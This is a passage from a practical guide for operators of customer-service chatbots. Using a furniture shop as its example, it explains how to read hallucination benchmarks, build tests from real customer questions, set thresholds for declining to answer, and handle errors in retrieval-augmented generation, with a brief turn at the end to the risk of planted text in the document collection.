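Complaints reveal only the false answers that somebody noticed. An operator can estimate the rest by looking up published scores for its model or by testing its own chatbot. Published scores are useful for choosing a model, but their test questions differ from those a shop's customers ask, and the headline figures are easy to misread. An operator's own test gives a better estimate and helps it decide when the chatbot should decline to answer.

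### What an 86 per cent hallucination rate means

In April 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent on its AA-Omniscience test, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. The two figures must be percentages of different things, because a model that gets 57 per cent of questions right can't get 86 per cent of them wrong.

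Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked each model 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models had no documents or search tools, and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. Another language model then sorted the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

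Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of those 43, or about 37, and abstained or gave partial answers on the other six or so.

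The rate therefore describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often it is wrong. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* confuses the two. It divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The correct calculation is 37 divided by 57, which gives 0.65, or about two false answers for every three correct ones.

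A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

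Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable illustrate the difference. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 but also answered more questions correctly. Its share of wrong answers was less than two percentage points higher, and the two models' net scores were level.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
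|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

### The newest scores

Fable 5.2 took a revised version of the test, so its row can't be compared with the others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the revision has 3,000 questions. The firm dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, corrected faulty ones, and removed 600 it had published.

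Fable 5.2 currently has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent each. Whatever their accuracy, they gave wrong answers to at most about 4 per cent of all the questions, compared with 12 per cent for Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent. A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate if it declines to answer most questions.

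Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for figures that measure something else. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's own announcement first gave rates of 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for Sol, then changed them within hours to 2 and 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users.

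The two organisations could both be right, even though one figure is 2 per cent and the other is 51. Before comparing such figures, a buyer needs to know which questions the testers asked, whether the model could search, what it was told about guessing, and what each percentage is a share of.

Even a well-explained score does not predict how well a shop's chatbot will perform. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Customers mostly ask easier questions, and a shop's chatbot usually has documents to answer from. The ranking of models also changed with the subject, and three developers each led in at least one of the test's six fields.

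For a system that looks up its facts, a model's tendency to guess may matter more than how much it knows. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit such systems. It answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of 26 per cent was among the lowest. An operator could use the published figures to pick three or four candidates and then test them on questions from its own customers.

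### Building a test from real questions

The furniture shop should test the whole chatbot that customers use, with the same documents, instructions and filters, because any of these can cause or prevent a false answer. The test needs three kinds of question.

Most of the questions should come from a random sample of the chat logs, with names and order numbers removed. If an employee makes up the questions, they will probably be tidier than real ones and use the shop's own vocabulary. Customers misspell product names, ask two things at once and leave out what they bought. A sample of only the interesting conversations would not show how often ordinary ones go wrong.

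The shop should then add questions that its documents do not answer. "Will the Alder sofa fit through a 70-centimetre door?" is a good one if nobody has recorded the sofa's depth without its legs. The chatbot should decline to answer or pass the customer to a person. Without such questions, the shop cannot tell whether the chatbot declines when the documents lack an answer or guesses every time.

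Questions with a false premise test whether the chatbot notices a customer's mistake. For example, a customer might ask, "Since you allow 60 days on sofas, do I need the original box?" when the store doesn't allow 60 days. A chatbot that answers only the part about the box in effect confirms the 60 days, so it should correct the customer first.

Someone who knows the shop's policies should write down the correct answers before anyone sees the chatbot's replies. Otherwise, the marker may accept a fluent reply as close enough. Writing the answers first also helps find questions with more than one answer. Jackson and colleagues had to fix questions like "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which could refer to many cases, so they changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. A shop can't rewrite its customers' questions, but it can record that the correct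 response to a vague one is to ask which product the customer means.

The marker also needs a rule for replies that are only partly right. If the chatbot gives the correct returns limit but adds that collection is free when it costs $60, the reply should count as false, because a customer may rely on the error. Declining should have its own category, or the shop won't notice if the chatbot avoids errors by refusing to help.

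A chatbot may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so the most important questions are worth asking several times. In a data-analysis test, Artificial Analysis runs every question five times and counts it as passed only if all five answers are correct. A shop could apply this standard to questions about refunds and safety.

The shop should also keep some of the test questions from whoever adjusts the chatbot. If that person rewrites the instructions until the chatbot passes all 300 questions, the score is no longer a good guide to how it will answer the next customer. Developers could similarly train on the published questions of a public test, though this does not seem to have distorted AA-Omniscience much. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on the public and private questions.

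### Checking an automated grader

Marking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so many testers have a language model compare each reply with the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human markers and chose the one that agreed with them most closely.

A grader's overall rate of agreement with people is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies are false, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 98 per cent of the time but finds none of the errors. The shop should check how many known false replies the grader catches. The shop can collect these from past complaints or create them by changing a figure in a correct reply.

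Wrongly rejected replies also distort the result. Suppose the grader catches 18 of the 20 false replies but rejects 10 of the 980 true ones. It then counts 28 errors, so the error rate appears to be 2.8 per cent instead of 2 per cent. People can correct this by reading all the replies the grader rejected, which takes little time, and a random sample of those it passed.

### How much a clean test proves

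Suppose the shop draws 300 questions at random from its logs and the chatbot answers them all without a false statement. If the chatbot's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A chatbot that gives a false answer to one question in a hundred would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

If the chatbot answers 300 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level statisticians commonly use. When a test finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions. If the shop has 100,000 chats a year with one answer each, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 1,000 false answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 questions without an error, and the shop could still give 100 false answers a year.

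The true error rate is also uncertain when the chatbot makes only a few errors. If it gets three of the 300 questions wrong, the best estimate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. Small differences between two chatbots are even less reliable. Suppose one makes three errors in 300 questions and another makes six. If the two were equally good, nine errors would still split at least this unevenly about half the time, so the shop has almost no reason to prefer the first.

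The calculation assumes that the 300 questions are independent and representative of what the chatbot will be asked. Asking 100 questions three times each does not give 300 independent questions, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The result also stops applying when the vendor updates the model or the shop changes its policy.

A random sample may contain very few questions on the topics that matter most. If 2 per cent of customers ask about returns, the 300 questions will include about six on the subject. The shop should test returns separately with a few hundred questions, then weight the results by how often customers ask about them. If the chatbot errs on 4 per cent of returns questions and 0.5 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.57 per cent. Without weighting, a test made up half of returns questions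 would give 2.25 per cent, about four times too high. The shop should also test unanswerable questions and questions with false premises separately, and report those results separately unless it knows how often customers ask such questions.

### The rule for declining

A test measures how often the chatbot's answers are wrong. The shop must also decide how high the chatbot's confidence must be before it answers, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

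Give a right answer 1 point, declining 0 points, and a wrong answer a penalty of L points. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule that Kalai and colleagues use:

answer only if p > L ÷ (1 + L)

- If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, L is 1 and the chatbot should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.
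- If L is 3, the threshold is 75 per cent.
- If L is 9, the threshold is 90 per cent.

Ordinary accuracy sets L, the points lost for each incorrect answer, at zero, so guessing can only raise the score. Artificial Analysis' net score sets L at 1. Fable 5.2 has the best net score, with 79 correct and 12 incorrect answers per 100, but those answers would earn only 43 points at L = 3 and minus 29 at L = 9. Unless it declined more often as the penalty rose, it would do worse at L = 9 than a model that declined every question and scored zero.

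The same calculation works with money. Suppose a right answer saves the shop $5 compared with passing the customer to an employee. One in ten customers given a wrong answer about returns relies on it, which costs the shop a $400 refund, or $40 on average per wrong answer. Handling complaints brings the average to $45, nine times what a right answer saves, so the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. If a wrong answer about parking costs only $5 in goodwill, the chatbot can be much less cautious and answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

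Declining can cost the shop money. At night, when no employee is available, some customers may give up and buy elsewhere. If the shop loses an average of $10 each time the chatbot declines a returns question, the comparison becomes 5p − 45(1 − p) > −10, and the threshold drops to 70 per cent. Before accepting more false answers, the shop should see whether it can reduce that loss, for example by offering to email the customer in the morning.

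This sum includes only the shop's own losses. A customer who misses a deadline because of a false answer may never complain. A consumer association can also sue without proving that anyone lost money, as the Hamm case showed. An operator therefore has good reason to set L higher than the figure it would calculate from refunds alone.

### Asking twice and comparing the answers

Kalai and colleagues tested whether caution would improve a model's score under a stated penalty for errors. In February 2026 they put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't.

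The questions did not mention scoring at first. The safeguard prevented many false answers, but also some correct ones. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct, ordinary | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
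| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Accuracy fell for every model, so a developer that competes on accuracy would reject the safeguard, but an operator should usually accept it. With the safeguard, Gemini gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the other three models, the threshold is even lower.

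The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The safeguard also helped at higher penalties. With no penalty, the instructions told the models always to make their best guess, so the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers. Accuracy then rose by one or two points. When the scoring rule is stated, a developer can therefore adopt the safeguard without lowering its score.

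Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. Grok's ordinary answers scored 0.02 points per question when the penalty of 1 was not stated, and 0.22 when it was. This suggests that an easy first step for a shop is to state a penalty for errors in the chatbot's instructions and test whether it declines more often when it should.

An instruction alone is not enough when wrong answers carry a high penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question, although the question included the penalty. They were too confident on these obscure facts. They might do better on a shop's questions, but an operator shouldn't assume that a model told to be 90 per cent sure will be right 90 per cent of the time.

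A smaller comparison in the same study suggests that some models can recognise questions they are likely to get wrong. GPT-5-mini normally abstained on 63.2 per cent of the questions, but on only 1.5 per cent when instructed to guess. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

The study used default settings and did not attempt a fair ranking of the models. Its questions have short answers, so it is easy to see whether two answers agree. Two long replies about a returns policy may agree on the number of days but differ on who pays for collection, so the shop would have to decide which parts must match.

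### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

The rule for declining requires the probability that an answer is correct, which a chatbot does not reliably provide by itself. An operator can estimate it by checking whether repeated answers agree, asking the model how sure it is, or reading signals from inside the model.

Agreement works with any model, including one that the operator rents over the internet. It is good at catching guesses, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Kalai. It takes more computing and slows the reply, since the safeguard needs two answers and a comparison. It also withholds a correct answer whenever the model gets the other one wrong.

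The safeguard's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes every time. If the shop allows 14 days for returns but the model has learned that 30 is normal, it may say 30 twice. An outdated returns page would also produce the same wrong answer however often the shop asked. In the SimpleQA experiment, about a third of Gemini's wrong answers and about two-thirds of Claude's got past the safeguard. When the two answers agreed, they were right only about 87 per cent of the time for Gemini, 75 for GPT-5, 71 for Grok and 63 for Claude, all below the 90 per cent that the shop needs for returns.

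Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes less computation, because it adds only a few words to the reply, but the percentage can be badly wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions, most models had a calibration error above 70 per cent. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right 20 per cent of the time has a gap of 70 percentage points. The gap may be smaller on ordinary questions, because the exam's questions were exceptionally hard.

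Good calibration alone would not prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Customers may still read an answer and ignore the stated confidence, so the operator has to withhold answers when that confidence is too low.

A chatbot's stated confidence can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a shop finds 200 test answers for which its chatbot gave a confidence of at least 95 per cent, and 170 of them were right. The shop should treat scores in that range as meaning about 85 per cent, which is enough to answer a question about parking but not one about returns. This works only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If the chatbot gives 95 per cent for every answer, the scores can't help the shop decide which questions it should decline.

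Internal signals include the probabilities that the model gives to its own words and the activity of its components. Reading them while the model runs can take little computation, but many rented models do not expose them, and someone has to build and test a detector. In 2026, a detector improved the decisions of the ten open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, but the detectors that Hu and colleagues tried did little better than chance on errors caused by misleading associations.

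These studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish which method is best. For a shop that rents its model, comparing two answers has the strongest evidence, and the model's stated confidence is cheap enough to check as well. A shop that runs an open model could add a detector. All three methods can miss an error that the model makes consistently, so a shop still needs the answers written in advance by someone who knows the policy.

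The shop can then choose a setting by comparing what each one gains and loses on the shop's own test. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions about returns and gets 960 right and 40 wrong. With the two-answer safeguard, it gets 900 right and 15 wrong, and declines 85. The safeguard loses 60 right answers and prevents 25 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth $5 and a wrong one costs $45, the chatbot's value rises from $3,000 to $3,825, before subtracting the cost of the extra computing. If the questions were about parking, where a mistake costs $5, the value would fall from $4,600 to $4,425. The shop should switch the safeguard on for returns and leave it off for parking.

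## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

A chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure will leave many customers without an answer. To answer more of them correctly, it needs the shop's policies, which retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies when a customer asks a question. Relevant documents usually make a model more accurate, but every step between a policy page and a reply can add an error.

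Suppose the furniture shop's returns page allows returns within 30 days of delivery but, three paragraphs down, excludes made-to-order sofas. The document collection also holds last year's returns page, which has a 60-day limit, and a page about the shop's free mattress collection.

### Splitting and ranking the documents

Software first splits each page into pieces, often a few hundred words long, because a short piece on one subject is easier to match to a question than a long page on many. If the split separates a shop's 30-day return rule from its exception for made-to-order goods, the search may find only the rule. The chatbot may then tell a customer with a made-to-order sofa, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days", and link to the right page, so nothing about the reply looks wrong. The shop can reduce this risk by splitting pages at their headings instead of at a fixed length, or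 by repeating the exception in every piece that contains the rule.

The search then ranks the pieces by how close their embeddings are to that of the question. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers. To compare the question's vector q with a piece's vector d, software commonly computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products, while |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question "How long do I have to return a sofa?" has the vector (2, 1, 0).

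| Piece | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's returns page | (3, 1, 0) | 0.99 |
| Current returns page | (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| Delivery page | (0, 1, 2) | 0.20 |

Last year's page ranks first because its wording is closer to the customer's, and the ranking doesn't depend on which page is current. The customer sees a 60-day limit with a link to a real page on the shop's website.

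Similar wording can also lead the search to the wrong subject. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools. They asked one tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. The tool offered a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. Similarly, a search of a furniture shop's documents might return details of the Alder Grande sofa when a customer asks about the Alder.

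The system passes only the k highest-ranked pieces to the model. If k is 1 in the example, the model receives only last year's page. If k is 2, it receives both pages and has to choose between 30 and 60 days. A larger k makes the right piece more likely to be included, but also adds irrelevant text that can distract the model. When the right piece ranks just below the cutoff, the chatbot may tell the customer that it has no information about returns, or it may make up an answer.

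### Writing the answer and attaching citations

When the retrieved passages leave something out, the model may fill the gap from memory. If the returns page gives the time limit but not how long a refund takes, the model might write, "You have 30 days to return the sofa, and we'll refund you within five working days." The customer sees a true statement and an invented one in the same sentence, followed by a single link to a page that supports only the first.

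A model can also merge two sources into a claim that appears in neither. It could combine the returns page and the mattress page and conclude that customers have 30 days to return a sofa and that collection is free. Both details come from real pages, but free collection applies only to mattresses. Google's AI Overview in the Munich case made a similar mistake when it connected a publisher with unrelated companies.

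Even with a single relevant passage, the model may confuse who did what. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's research tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant in the case.

Finally, the system attaches citations. The model may write them as it answers, or software may look for matching pages afterward. In the second design, a link can lead to a page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence. The link is real, so the customer has to read the page to discover the problem. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a lawyer who asked the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools about temporary insanity in Missouri. The reply sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not support it.

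### Legal research tools sold as reliable

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its RAG tool, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh and colleagues tested these products in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not select questions that made the tools look bad. They marked every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but lacked citations for its main points.

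| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 62% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval probably helped, but the results did not match the advertising. The LexisNexis slogan could be true only if it meant that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as valid law and cited the case that had overturned it.

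Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's, often after it had found relevant documents. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. The researchers inferred these causes from the documents each tool listed, because they could not inspect the systems.

Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions instead of sampling what lawyers ask, and both companies have since changed their products. The range of 17 to 33 per cent is therefore evidence about the claims made in 2024, but it does not measure the error rate of today's tools.

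Later tests used different questions, so they do not measure how much the same products have improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws answered 58 per cent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent. Answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI found only 29 per cent of the laws it should have found.

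STARA, a tool that some of the same researchers helped develop, scored 83 per cent. It keeps each legal provision together with the definitions, cross-references and wider section it depends on, much as the shop could keep an exception with its rule. The score is encouraging evidence for that design, but STARA also differs from the commercial tools in other ways. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave the other tools. They later found that the official answers had missed some state laws, and correcting the answers raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. But they mainly checked STARA's apparent errors, so only its uncorrected 83 per cent is comparable with the other scores.

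*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four models, on 317 questions about the EU's data-protection regulation and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8 and 48 per cent of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support. Keyword search worked better than embeddings with GPT-5 but worse with GPT-4, so an operator needs to test the search method and the model together.

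The risk of error grows with the length of an answer. The best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, made about 18 claims in each answer about data protection. Only 1.5 per cent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20 per cent of its answers contained at least one such claim. If each claim independently had a 1.5 per cent chance of being unsupported or contradicted, the figure would be 24 per cent (1 − 0.985¹⁸). A shop's chatbot that gives only the returns limit has fewer chances to go wrong.

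The same system's 8 per cent figure on the civil code deserves some caution. Das and colleagues also report that 17 per cent of those answers contained a contradicted claim. The share with a contradicted claim can't be higher than the share with a contradicted or unsupported claim if both figures describe the same set of claims, so the two figures probably come from different checking methods.

Lawyers also make mistakes, and they scored lower than four AI tools, including ChatGPT, in a 200-question test by the evaluation company Vals AI, according to Legal.io's *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. LawNext (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A lawyer who uses such a tool still has to read the sources. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking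 statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

A RAG system may give a false answer because the search missed the necessary information or because the model misused it. To tell these apart, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked whether the retrieved passages contained enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passages would be sufficient if they also included the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

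A language model can judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question before anyone knows the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three public tests. In one of them, the passages were insufficient for 55 per cent of the questions. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made the passages sufficient somewhat more often, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

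Documents made the models less likely to decline to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6 per cent with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2. Some of this fall is welcome, since the passages often supplied the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and some when they were sufficient. A shop whose chatbot declines properly without documents should test it again with a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer, such as a page on sofa care.

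Joren and colleagues found that blocking every answer whose passages are insufficient would also block many correct answers, because the models were still right on 35 to 62 per cent of such questions. Sometimes the models had already learned the answer, and sometimes they guessed correctly between yes and no. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and let the operator choose how cautious to be. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10 per cent.

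The tests used models from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction is still useful. Strict blocking makes more sense for the shop than it did in these tests, because a model may well have learned a fact about a famous actor in training, but what it learned there is poor evidence of the shop's current returns limit.

Other tests give the model a document and measure only how well its answer stays within it. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) also requires the answer to be detailed enough to help the user, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing very little. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with 83.6 per cent. Google DeepMind (2025) later compared 15 models on a revised version with better automated judges, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. A high score is a good reason to shortlist a model, but the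 test supplies the right document, so it does not measure whether a shop's search will find it.

### How often AI search summaries match their sources

Outsiders can test Google's AI Overviews, a RAG system, on a large scale because most overviews link to their sources. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected 7,583 overviews of trending searches. A language model split them into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. About 11 per cent of the claims lacked proper support: 7 per cent did not appear on any cited page, 2.7 per cent contradicted a cited page, and 1.4 per cent were claims on which the cited pages disagreed. One overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, although a cited page explained that the mission would only loop around it.

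The 11 per cent figure is probably too high. The researchers could not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited, and weather pages had often changed before the researchers could save them. If the social media and video pages supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5 per cent.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. A checking program called HallOumi found support for only 47 per cent of the cited statements it could assess. Correcting for the program being stricter than people raised the estimate to 57 per cent, with a plausible range of 45 to 69. Of all statements, 21 per cent were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping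 the child awake, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, used a newer version to test overviews on SimpleQA questions for the *New York Times*. In early 2026, 91 per cent of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Accuracy had improved since Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support had risen from 37 to 56 per cent.

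The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports Google's objection that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old test full of errors. Errors in the answer key could distort the 91 per cent figure, but they do not affect whether a cited page supports a sentence. That second measure has a more serious problem, because Oumi compared the overviews only with the short extracts that Google's links pointed to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported.

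| Study | Questions | Text used for checking | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Trending searches | Full cited pages | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, 44 words long on average | Cited pages | About 43% of cited claims |
| Oumi | Short factual questions | Linked extracts | 33% |

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that cited pages supported 95 per cent of health claims, though in only 74 overviews, so the subject of the questions does not explain the gap. Longer and more complicated questions may account for part of it, and strict checking programs for another part. Strictness can't explain all of it, because people who checked 100 of the statements Agnoli and colleagues collected found support for only 67.

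Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Gemini may have relied mainly on its memory, or Google's system may have looked for links after generating the text; the study could not determine which. Either way, a link next to a sentence was little help in judging whether the answer was right. Yet *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which more citations made an answer seem more credible to readers, whether or not the citations supported it.

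### Choosing safeguards for the shop's chatbot

When misstating a rule could cost money, the shop can quote its policy word for word instead of letting the model paraphrase it. The safest method is for the model to select a passage and for ordinary software to copy the text, since a model told to quote may still change a word, turning "within 30 days of delivery" into "within 30 days of purchase". The quotation must include the exceptions, and the chatbot should not put its own summary above it, because many customers will read only the summary. The replies will sound stiffer, and customers will have to apply the rule to their own case. These drawbacks are acceptable for refunds and warranties, but probably not for advice on choosing a fabric.

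When the model writes its own text, a second program can check each claim against the passages before the customer sees the reply. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* provides some evidence that this is feasible. Its checker's verdicts matched people's in 98 of 100 cases. But the step before it, which split the text into claims, missed about one fact in six. A shop that checks only the extracted claims would leave those facts unchecked.

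A checker can also be too strict, as HallOumi was. If it wrongly rejects one supported claim in twenty, and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of fully supported replies that contain eight claims (1 − 0.95⁸). The shop could remove only the rejected sentence, if the rest still makes sense, or have the model try again. Checking is less work and more reliable when replies are short.

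The shop should also remove superseded documents from the collection that the chatbot searches, which may be separate from the public website. If it still needs last year's returns page for customers who bought under the old terms, it can record when each page applied and have the software select the page by order date before the similarity search. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a real legal source supports a claim only if it applies at the right time and place.

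A retrieval system has to filter its documents before the model writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspected the system removed citations to overturned cases after writing the answer. Users saw the outdated rule without the link that would have shown them it was outdated.

Limiting a chatbot to listed topics reduces the number of questions for which no relevant passage exists. But the topics must match the documents. A small collection does not protect customers if the chatbot still accepts every question. Ask Practical Law AI, for example, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, and its accuracy suffered when people asked about law in general. It gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of the questions and hallucinated almost as often as it answered accurately.

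Removing old pages is usually the best first step because it takes little effort and prevents an error that the claim checker would miss. Quotation and topic limits are also fairly simple to set up. Claim checking takes more work and computing, so it is most worthwhile where the chatbot must combine several passages.

### When the document itself is wrong

Grounding makes an answer depend on the retrieved passages, so a system that follows them faithfully will repeat their errors. Joren and colleagues deliberately define sufficient context to include passages that give a definite but wrong answer.

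Suppose an employee updating the returns page mistakenly types 90 days instead of 30. The search finds the page, the chatbot quotes it exactly, the link supports the quotation, and the claim checker approves the answer. If the model instead answered "30 days" from memory, the checker would reject the correct answer as unsupported. The same would happen if an outsider had planted the wrong figure.

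The shop can catch this error only by comparing the page with something outside the document collection, such as the terms its manager approved. Someone who knows those terms should approve each change to a policy page before the chatbot can search it.

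## Protecting the document collection from planted text

The furniture shop is still exposed after approving every change to its policy pages if its chatbot also searches customer reviews, support tickets and a shared drive. A sentence about returns in any of these can reach the model as easily as one from the returns page. The shop needs to know who can add text to each source, and then decide which questions the chatbot may use each source to answer.

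### Who can write to the collection

Similarity search ranks text by its subject and wording, whoever wrote it. The shop has to judge the authors itself.

| Source | Who can add text | Use it for questions about returns? |
|---|---|---|
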